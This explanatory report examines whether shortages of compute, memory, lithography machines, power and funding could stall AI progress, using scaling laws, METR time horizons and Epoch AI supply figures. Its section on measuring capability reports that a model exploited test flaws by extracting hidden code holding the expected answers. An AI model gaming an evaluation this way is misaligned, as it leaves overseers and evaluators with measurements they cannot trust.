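# Whether supply limits will stall AI development without a technical breakthrough

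## What would count as a plateau, and what as a breakthrough

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) uses neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the model. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data, and the training program adjusts the numbers after each batch of predictions to make the next ones slightly better. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as programming problems, and the program adjusts the numbers according to how well the model did. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a user, is called inference.

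Training and inference both use computing power, or compute. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to *AI in 2030*, a report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. Growth at that rate needs ever more chips, memory, electricity, data and money, and some forecasters expect at least one of these to run short before 2030. They disagree about whether AI would then stop improving, and whether only a technical breakthrough could restart progress.

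### What compute buys

A FLOP, the unit of compute, is one arithmetic operation. Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, took 4e25 FLOP (a 4 followed by 25 zeros). Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days. One H100 can do about 1e15 operations a second at the precision Meta chose, so the cluster could in principle have done about 1e26 in that time. It did about 40% of that, since chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other.

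Companies now use many kinds of AI chip, which analysts convert into H100-equivalents. A chip four times as fast as an H100 counts as four. This conversion covers only raw arithmetic, so it can understate how much work the chips can do. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that in one year, capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

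More training compute lowers a model's prediction error in a regular way, which researchers call a scaling law. In its simplest form:

error = floor + A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, the floor is the error that no amount of compute removes, and researchers estimate A and α from many training runs. (Fuller versions of the formula include a separate term for data.) Suppose α is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the error above the floor by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. A second 11% cut takes a hundred times the original compute. Because each equal percentage cut requires multiplying compute by the same factor, a developer who adds the same *amount* of compute each year gets smaller and smaller improvements.

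More compute lowers the error, and so does algorithmic progress, which means better methods that reach the same result with less compute. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's did, a run of 1e26 FLOP does what would have taken 3e26 a year ago. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods.

### Three claims that share a word

Someone who predicts a plateau may mean that compute will grow more slowly, that capability will grow more slowly, or that capability will stop growing. It is easy to slide from evidence about chips and power stations, which bears on compute, to a conclusion about capability. A small calculation shows the gap between them. Let compute grow fourfold a year while methods improve threefold, and then let a shortage cut the growth of compute to twofold:

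- Before: 4 × 3 = 12-fold effective compute a year, or 1.08 tenfold steps
- After: 2 × 3 = 6-fold effective compute a year, or 0.78 tenfold steps

Progress, measured in tenfold steps, continues at 72% of its old pace. If compute stopped growing altogether, the threefold yearly gain from methods would still sustain 44% of that pace. These are round numbers for illustration, and their weak point is the assumption that the gain from methods stays threefold. *AI in 2030* points to some evidence that new algorithms themselves depend on growing compute. If compute stopped growing and the yearly gain from methods dropped to 1.3-fold, progress would fall to about a tenth of its old pace.

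The two rates can also diverge in the other direction. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent August to October 2026 reviewing internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the change to the use of AI in development. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful.

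A capability plateau is best defined as a period of years in which the best models improve much more slowly than before, or not at all. Any threshold for "much more slowly" is a convention, but a quarter of the earlier pace or less, lasting at least two years, seems reasonable. By that standard, a slowdown to 72% or 44% of the earlier pace is not a plateau, but a slowdown to a tenth is.

### Breakthroughs and routine improvement

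At any given time, one input, the binding constraint, limits how fast AI develops, and more of the other inputs would not help. A breakthrough is a new method or device that lifts a binding constraint and goes beyond the usual yearly improvement.

The Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, is clearly a breakthrough because it let developers process all the words of a passage in parallel and so use far more chips on one model. The steady gain in chips' energy efficiency is clearly not one, even though Epoch AI's estimate of 1.28-fold a year from 2010 to 2024 compounds to about 32-fold. People disagree about whether reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, count as a breakthrough.

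*AI in 2030* gives both sides of the dispute over whether reasoning models were a breakthrough. Reinforcement learning made extra compute at inference far more useful and brought sudden jumps on several tests, which looks like a breakthrough. But many researchers had predicted that something of the kind would be needed, it worked only once models had become large enough, and its results improve with more training compute. If reasoning models were a breakthrough, the field has had one recently and might well have another. If larger models made them possible, a shortage of compute should make such surprises rarer.

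A shortage can also end without a breakthrough, if suppliers build more factories and power stations or if routine improvements add up until supply no longer limits progress. Anyone who says that *only* a breakthrough could restart progress has to show that both would take too long.

### Two measures of capability

Whether AI has reached a plateau depends on how one measures it. Single tests are poor guides, since Epoch AI finds that the best models tend to get nearly everything right within one to three years. Scores then level off because of the test's limits, even if AI is still improving. Two measures are designed to avoid this problem.

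The time horizon expresses capability as a length of task. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks in its collection, which consists mainly of software work, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, in essence:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, and h is the 50% time horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's values as about 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 of August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026.

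METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a 12-hour horizon measure a task's difficulty for people, and that models usually finish much faster. The figure does not mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours, and it doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, though they were growing at similar rates. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, adds that succeeding half the time is a low bar. He also notes that the chart doesn't show what caused the gains, and suspects that much of the recent rise came from tools around the model. This second objection matters more for the question of compute, because a rising horizon is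 evidence that models improved but not that compute caused the improvement.

The measure is also imprecise. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also objects that the tasks are contrived and that the people METR timed were too few and unrepresentative. One of the measure's main designers, writing for METR (2026), concedes much of this about individual models but defends the long-run doubling rate, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length and errors in the human times therefore barely change it. That seems right for the trend over several years. The argument is weaker for a recent change of pace, such as a plateau, because most of the longer tasks have no human timings.

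Cheating also makes the newest measurements harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs in which the model had exploited flaws in the test, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. By then, METR had declared values above 16 hours unreliable on its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. For example, they designed evaluations for METR's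 staff, who found none of them useful.

The other measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), merges 41 tests into one scale. Epoch AI infers how hard each test is from models that have taken several, so an old model and a new one can be compared even if they share no test. The scale is arbitrary, fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Differences and slopes can be compared, but a score of 150 does not mean "15% more capable" than 130. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That is some 24 points above GPT-5 after about 15 months, or 19 points a year, which is faster than the earlier trend. A plateau would be a rise of less than a quarter of that pace, or about five points a year.

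The index inherits the faults of its tests. Developers can tune models to well-known ones, and specialised models score low however good they are in their own field. Converting index points into METR's time horizons may also overstate what models can do. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the horizon. At that rate, a 24-point gain would turn GPT-5's 3 hours into about 84, or two working weeks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations of this sort greatly overstate what models do in real work. Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* give him some support: in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on an estimated 35% of its own research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is far below what the conversion implies, but the rise from 13% in March does not look like a plateau.

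### Epoch's 2024 estimate

In August 2024, Epoch AI published the best-known attempt to estimate how far compute could grow. It asked whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, and examined four possible limits. For each limit, it estimated the supply one developer might obtain, then calculated the largest training run that supply would allow, assuming a run lasts two to nine months.

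| Limit | Supply Epoch expected by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments) | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | No supply; a limit on speed | 3e30 to 1e32 |

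Latency is the least familiar of these. Training steps must run one after another, and each takes some minimum time, so beyond a certain point extra chips cannot make training faster.

Epoch judged that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips. That is 10,000 times the roughly 2e25 FLOP used for GPT-4, and about the same increase in scale as from GPT-2, which produced rudimentary text in 2019, to GPT-4. The existing trend of fourfold growth a year would lead to a similar figure, 1.6e29 FLOP, six years after Llama 3.1's 4e25. Even the low end of the estimate for power across many sites, 2e28 FLOP, would have allowed growth of about 2.8-fold a year, which is only a compute slowdown in the terms used above.

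Epoch estimated what was technically feasible and left largely open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. It made the estimate before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and before developers devoted large amounts of compute to reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning at inference, so it used the size of a single training run as its measure. In *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch still expected the trends to last until 2030, and listed a change in investor sentiment and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

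### The questions in order

A judgement about a stall has to pass through several steps, and an error in an early one carries through to the end:

1. How fast is compute growing now, and can its buyers keep paying?
2. Which physical input binds first (chips, memory, electricity or sites), when does it bind, and what rate of growth does it still permit?
3. How much does AI progress slow when compute slows by that amount?
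4. Does training data run short before any of these, or make the effect worse?
5. Could better use of data, better algorithms or new hardware make up the difference, and how soon?
6. When computing and other industries met limits of this kind, how often did progress stall, and what ended the stall?
7. Taken together, how likely is a capability plateau, and how likely is it that only a breakthrough would end it?

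## How fast AI computing power is growing and who can pay for it

Compute is growing somewhere between 2.5- and 5-fold a year, depending on what one counts. Most of the public estimates come from Epoch AI, including all of these:

| Quantity | Growth a year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of new chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | since 2024 |
| Installed stock of AI chips | about 3-fold | 2025 |
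| Largest single data centre | 3.3-fold | since August 2024 |
| OpenAI's total compute | about 4-fold | 2024 and 2025 |
| Largest language-model training runs | 5-fold | since 2020 |

A shortage would show first in sales of new chips, because sales depend on both what factories deliver and what buyers pay for. Nobody publishes total sales, so researchers estimate them from revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates how many of each model Nvidia sold from the company's quarterly AI chip revenue, estimated prices, and Nvidia's statements about its shipments. It then compares the result with Nvidia's own count of 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025.

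The installed stock is the sum of past sales, so a slowdown in sales can take a year or more to become noticeable in the stock's growth. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The stock had tripled during the year, which means that about 13 million of those arrived in 2025. If purchases now grow 2.5-fold each year, the stock will grow 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, with its growth rate gradually approaching 2.5-fold.

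The computing power of the largest single site matters for training runs that need their chips close together. Epoch AI finds that this record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, lists the current record as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be growth of only about 2.2-fold a year, but it is weak evidence of slowing because the record moves in jumps and plans change.

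The compute used in training runs has grown faster than the performance of the machines they run on. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, which is growth of about 2.5-fold a year. More chips and better chips contributed equally. A fivefold yearly rise in training compute therefore also required something else, such as longer runs, which can't keep lengthening indefinitely. The evidence for the fivefold figure is weak for recent models because developers of closed models have disclosed little since early 2025.

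A frontier developer's total compute, which includes the experiments behind a model as well as its final training run, is the most informative measure for judging whether progress will stall. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its total over several years. Its data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a 17-fold rise in two years.

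### Why the estimate fell from 3.3 to 2.5

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of new chips was growing 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October it put the growth at 2.5-fold a year. Most of the difference comes from the choice of starting date rather than from a slowdown during 2026.

The January fit began in 2022, so it included the rush for chips that followed ChatGPT's release. The chip models in Epoch's table add up to sales of about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 a year later, a nearly sixfold rise. The October fit excludes that rise because it starts in 2024. One year of sixfold growth followed by two of 2.5-fold growth averages just over 3.3-fold a year, which roughly matches the January estimate, although a regression weights the quarters differently from a simple average. Both estimates are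 therefore consistent with steady growth of 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

An older Epoch AI series, which counts only Nvidia's chips, supports treating 2023 as the exception. In that series, the installed total had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Epoch AI also revises the underlying data between editions. Its *Changelog* records a January 2026 revision that significantly altered the estimated computing power of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs.

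Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales slowed further during 2026, but the effect is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. Such a lull would fit the earlier pattern. Epoch AI estimates that average computing performance per dollar of chip spending rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell.

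A new generation of chips can quickly raise total computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips. If the pause before Rubin explains the weak quarters, growth should recover once Rubin sales enter the data. Continued weakness after that would be much better evidence of a slowdown.

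### Developers can outgrow the industry for a few years

OpenAI has quadrupled its compute each year while the world's stock tripled, which is possible only because frontier developers started with a modest share. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. (xAI has since become part of SpaceX, as SpaceXAI.)

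That range mostly reflects uncertainty about how long buyers take to install chips. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Epoch's later median estimates for the three companies add up to 3.5 million, which is 22% of the larger total or 30% of the smaller. Adding Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory brings the sum to 6.1 million, or between 38% and 51%. Epoch wrote in May that the five together probably had less than half, which still looks right, though their share is close to half if installation is slow.

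Most of the remaining compute does other work. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total and used about half of that for its cloud business. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Some of the rest goes to smaller AI companies and to models for pictures, biology and robotics. Frontier developers mostly rent their compute, so they can bid for this capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold about 71% of all AI compute.

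How long can they keep taking a larger share? Suppose two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year. If the world's total grows by a factor of g each year, their share after t years is:

share = 20% × (4/g)^t

If g is 3, as Epoch assumed in its illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic reach 80% of the world's compute in late 2030, 4.8 years after the end of 2025. If g is 2.5, the more recent growth rate for new chips, they reach 80% in just under three years, at the end of 2028. The Signal reports that the chip analyst Dylan Patel expects the two companies to hold most of the world's compute by 2028. This roughly matches the formula, in which they pass 50% at the end of 2027 if g is 2.5 or early in 2029 if g is 3.

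The squeeze on other users would start before the two developers reached 80% of the world's compute. If the world has 100 units of compute, the two developers start with 20 and everyone else with 80. If the total then grows 2.5-fold a year and the developers' compute grows fourfold, everyone else's rises to 170 units after one year and 305 after two, then falls to about 283 in the third. Google's cloud customers and Meta's advertising business would have less compute than the year before, and they would surely bid up the price before that happened.

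Deals between frontier developers don't change their combined share of computing power. For example, Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from SpaceX, which raises Anthropic's share and lowers SpaceX's.

Once developers have no more compute to take from others, their combined compute can grow only as fast as the industry's. Its growth would fall from about 4-fold a year to 2.5- or 3-fold, even without a new shortage. OpenAI's plans show early hints of this slowdown. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025, down from threefold. Better chips would add to that, so its compute could still grow more than threefold a year.

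### What continued growth would cost

Growth in compute equals growth in spending multiplied by growth in the compute each dollar buys. In May 2026, Epoch AI used a historical rate of about 30% a year for the second factor. At that rate, spending must grow about 3.1-fold a year (4/1.3) for compute to grow fourfold. OpenAI's budget is consistent with this, as it has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025.

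In August Epoch AI published a higher estimate of 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval: 36% to 66%). At that rate spending has to grow 2.7-fold a year. The estimate covers only the chip and leaves out servers and buildings, whose costs probably fall more slowly, so it may be too high for a whole data centre. But it fits the recent past well. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year, and 1.7 × 1.49 is about 2.5, which is the growth Epoch measures in new chips.

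Epoch suggests $1 trillion as a possible figure for capital spending on AI in 2027. Carrying it forward gives these amounts, in trillions of dollars:

| Year | Compute 4-fold, dollar buys 30% more | Compute 4-fold, dollar buys 49% more | Compute 2.5-fold, dollar buys 30% more | Compute 2.5-fold, dollar buys 49% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2028 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
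| 2029 | 9.5 | 7.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 2030 | 29 | 19 | 7.1 | 4.7 |

World output is a little over $100 trillion a year. Fourfold growth across the whole industry would cost between a sixth and a quarter of that by 2030. Epoch concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy, and it is hard to see another way. Frontier developers can avoid the full effect of this limit until about 2028 or later by taking compute from others.

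The columns for 2.5-fold growth show what the industry is already doing. Even at that rate, spending would reach 4% to 7% of world output in 2030. This is possible, but investors would have to increase their already very high spending by at least two thirds every year for three more years. Unless AI revenue grows enormously, funding limits alone make some slowdown in compute growth before 2030 more likely than not.

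Epoch AI finds that the cloud companies' capital spending now takes up most of their operating profits. Bogaart and colleagues report that this spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and Supply Side AI's *Week in Review*, an industry newsletter, gives a 2026 forecast of $725 billion for the four largest companies. The companies can't keep raising their investment by 70% a year unless their profits grow nearly as fast or they borrow the difference.

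Revenue is the best argument that funding for computing power will continue. Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales projected over a year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. Its spending on computing power was expected to double from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, an annual rate of $24 billion. On those figures, revenue covered the computing power and left money for other costs.

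Those figures show that a frontier developer can afford to keep tripling its annual spending for another year or two, but not that it can do so until 2030. If Anthropic's revenue tripled every year from $45 billion, it would pass $1.2 trillion by May 2029, which is more than 1% of world output. Epoch thinks the growth of early 2026, equivalent to 80-fold over a full year, is almost certainly not sustainable. But revenue can grow much more slowly than that and still pay for the 2.5-fold path for some time.

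If spending stopped rising, the stock of computing power would still grow. Suppose purchases of computing power grow 2.5-fold in 2026 and again in 2027, after which the industry spends the same amount every year and each dollar buys 30% more computing power than the year before. The stock would still grow 1.8-fold in 2028, 1.6-fold in 2029 and 1.5-fold in 2030. Retiring old machines would hardly change this, since all the chips sold through 2025 would make up only about 5% of the stock in 2029. Investors would have to cut spending deeply to stop the growth altogether.

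### Whether there is enough demand

Investors will keep paying only if customers want what the chips produce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the number of tokens the world could generate with the number people might want. Demand appears to be growing about 10-fold a year, while the capacity to serve a fixed model grows 3.4-fold.

The supply estimate takes one large open model, Kimi K2.6, and asks how many tokens it could write on all the Blackwell chips of two types sold by the end of 2025, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute. For each stage of the work, the researchers calculated how long the arithmetic would take and how long it would take to move data to and from memory, and used the longer time. They then adjusted the result to match 111 test runs on real machines. The answer depends heavily on how much text the model has to read first:

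- 8,000 tokens read for every 1,000 written: 20 billion written tokens a second
- 25,000 tokens read: 6 billion
- 128,000 tokens read: 500 million

Long requests are typical of AI agents, which may read a large body of code before changing any of it. These requests depend more on memory, which is also in short supply.

The demand estimate is much rougher, at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. Epoch reached it partly by extrapolating from heavy use at Apple and Meta to every programmer in the world who uses AI daily. If demand grows 10-fold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to capacity rises about 2.9-fold a year. Using the middle estimate of capacity, demand would catch up within five months if it starts at 4 billion tokens a second, and in about three years if it starts at 200 million. For the longest requests, the high estimate of demand is already eight times what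 the chips could supply.

The 10-fold figure counts tokens that Google and other providers processed, so it measures what they could supply. Their chips and memory didn't improve nearly that fast, so most of the difference must have come from smaller or more efficient models, from chips that had been idle or from chips moved off other work. A token from a small model summarising search results also counts the same as one from a frontier model writing software. The number of tokens can therefore grow tenfold while demand for computing grows much more slowly.

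The 3.4-fold figure is also uncertain. It reflects the faster growth in compute that Epoch measured before its October estimate, which would make it too high. But capacity for running agents has grown faster, at the 4.6-fold a year mentioned earlier. Neither correction brings growth in supply close to 10-fold, and the market did tighten, with the hourly price of renting an AI chip rising by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

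Such a shortage also affects research directly, because a developer must divide its chips between serving customers and building better models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research and training a larger share in 2024. If research and training's share had been 60% in 2024, for example, their compute would have grown about 3.3-fold while the total quadrupled.

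The technology analyst Benedict Evans regards the shortage of computing power as temporary. While capacity is scarce, each chip earns a high rent, so investors have good reason to buy more, and how fast computing power grows depends on how quickly factories and power suppliers can deliver. If he is right and supply catches up, rents will fall, and companies that borrowed to build data centres may earn less than they planned. Plentiful compute would help developers at first, but cloud companies could then cut their orders, and growth would slow for lack of money even though factories had capacity to spare.

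## The limits in chip, memory and lithography supply

Investors can only buy the chips that factories produce, however much they are willing to spend. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes processors designed by Nvidia, Google and others. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the memory, and TSMC packages the two together. All four manufacturers depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

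Memory is the scarcest of these inputs in 2026 and will probably remain so through 2027. ASML's lithography machines may become the limit in 2028 or 2029. Neither shortage would stop compute from growing, but a shortage of machines could cut the growth in yearly sales of computing power from 2.5-fold to about 1.5-fold.

### From wafer to finished chip

Chipmakers print many copies of a chip on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Labels such as 5 nm and 3 nm (nanometres) refer to successive generations of the manufacturing process, and newer generations have smaller numbers. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to each AI processor and feed it data quickly. Conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between the processor and memory, so TSMC mounts them on a thin layer of silicon wiring, using a method it calls CoWoS.

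| Input | Supplier | Recent output | Lead time | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers, 3 to 5 nm | TSMC, about 90% | 3.2 to 3.5 million in 2025 | 2 to 3 years for a new factory | Little extra before 2027 |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 | Shorter than for a chip factory | Grew about fivefold in two years |
| HBM | SK Hynix (57%), Samsung, Micron | $35 billion of sales in 2025 | About 2 years for a new factory | New plants from late 2027 and 2028 |
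| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 44 in 2025, about 65 in 2026 | 12 to 18 months from order to delivery | About 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028 |

TSMC doesn't publish its wafer or packaging volumes. Epoch AI infers the wafer volumes from TSMC's revenue and takes the packaging volumes from trade publications, so both figures are approximate.

Packaging was the first of these inputs to run short, in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and has since raised that capacity about fivefold. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026), a consultancy's newsletter, describes the bottleneck as loosening in the first half of 2026. This shortage eased within about a year through ordinary investment, without a breakthrough. But packaging is much simpler than making chips, so the other shortages may well last longer.

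Processor wafers were easier to get in 2025 because AI used few of them. By Epoch AI's estimate, the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment, and AI companies could get more by outbidding those buyers. If AI's use of wafers doubled every year and total output stayed the same, its share would rise from 12% to 96% in three years. Total output will grow, but the calculation shows that outbidding other buyers can only help for a few years.

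Supply is already short at 3 nm, the process Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. In the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel says that Google asked TSMC for more wafers and learned it could get perhaps 5% to 10% more in 2026. TSMC was already working on orders for 2027.

Paying more doesn't shorten the wait much, because most of the wait is construction time. A chip factory takes two to three years to build, compared with less than a year for a data centre, partly because the factory's air has to be almost free of particles. Once the building is finished, the manufacturer still has to install many kinds of machine and tune thousands of steps to work together. Even in a working factory, processors are made about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship.

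### The memory shortage

HBM is made of DRAM, the same type of memory that phones and PCs use, but it holds only a quarter to a third as many bits per unit of wafer area. Vertical connections through the stack and the circuits for a much wider data path take up some of the area on each memory chip. One faulty chip can also spoil a whole stack.

In return, HBM is much faster than ordinary memory. Patel calculates that one stack of HBM4, the newest type, has 2,048 data lines that each carry 10 billion bits a second, or about 2.5 terabytes a second in total. Ordinary memory along the same 13 millimetres of the processor's edge would deliver 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, 20 to 40 times less. Using it would save wafers, but the processors would spend much of their time waiting for data.

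Nvidia's B300 chip carries 288 gigabytes of HBM. Making that HBM takes as much wafer area as making roughly 860 to 1,150 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 72 to 96 phones with 12 gigabytes each. Ten million B300s would therefore use as much wafer area as the memory for 720 to 960 million such phones, and manufacturers sell only about 1.1 billion phones of all kinds a year.

This competition pushed up the price of ordinary memory too. Wing VC's *The AI Memory Stack* reports that DRAM prices rose 93% to 98% in a single quarter of early 2026. Patel estimates that they roughly tripled over a longer period, from $3 or $4 a gigabyte to $12, which adds about $100 to the cost of an iPhone. Forecasters disagree about how much consumers will cut back. Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that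 phone shipments would fall by 8.4% in 2026. Patel expected a fall from 1.1 billion to 800 million, or 27%. If he is right, AI companies will get more memory from the phone market than Gartner's figures imply.

Memory is also the largest part of the cost of making an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component costs rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, with a range of 54% to 73% under the most extreme assumptions. The processor itself accounts for about 13% and packaging for 15%. At those shares, doubling the price of HBM would raise a chip's component cost by 63%, compared with 13% for doubling the price of the processor. Nvidia and other sellers add large margins to these costs, so the percentage increase for buyers would be smaller.

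#### Why supply responded late

Memory makers lost money in 2023 and, according to Patel, built no new factories for three to four years. Demand then rose quickly because reasoning models and agents work through long texts, and the processor has to keep a working record of each text in memory. Patel says his firm saw this coming in 2024, but prices took about a year to reflect it, and memory makers took another three to six months to start building. Since construction takes two years, he expects no meaningful new factory space until late 2027 or 2028.

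The announced plans fit that estimate. SK Hynix aims to complete a $13 billion plant for packaging and testing HBM at the end of 2027. Samsung expects its next factory at Pyeongtaek to open by 2028, and Micron expects the first output from a $9.6 billion plant in Hiroshima in 2028.

The companies have reason to be careful, because a factory ordered while prices are high opens two or three years later, when competitors' new factories may be opening too. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, Howell (2026) names future overcapacity as a risk of the current boom. Long contracts move some of that risk to buyers. SK Hynix has already signed agreements covering more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).

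A lack of money is clearly not limiting SK Hynix in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) cites reports that large customers offered to pay for the company's new production lines and the ASML machines inside them. SK Hynix also raised $26.5 billion from American investors in July.

#### What the suppliers expect

In March 2026 Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, said that the industry's wafer supply was more than 20% below demand and would not catch up until around 2030. CNA's *SK Hynix CEO sees worst-ever memory supply shortage in 2027* (2026) reports a July forecast by SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history and that demand would exceed the company's capacity even beyond 2030. 杨's *SK海力士CEO：2027年将迎来史上最严重存储芯片短缺* reports that Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra,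 said in June that it was unclear when supply would catch up.

The forecasts of a long memory shortage come from companies that sell memory, and such forecasts encourage customers to sign contracts at high prices. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK Hynix took in a record $78.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The contracts are better evidence than the forecasts, because the buyers would lose money if memory became cheap. They support the forecast of a shortage through 2028. Claims that it will last until 2030 are much weaker, because several large factories will have opened by then and nobody knows how much AI companies will be able to spend.

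If the memory shortage left AI companies 20% short, like everyone else, sales of computing power would double in a year when they would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold. AI companies will probably do better, because they can outbid phone and PC makers, and consumer devices still account for more than half of memory demand. The shortage therefore seems likely to make chips expensive and slow growth somewhat until 2028, but it is not reason enough by itself to expect a stall.

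### How EUV machines work and why ASML makes so few

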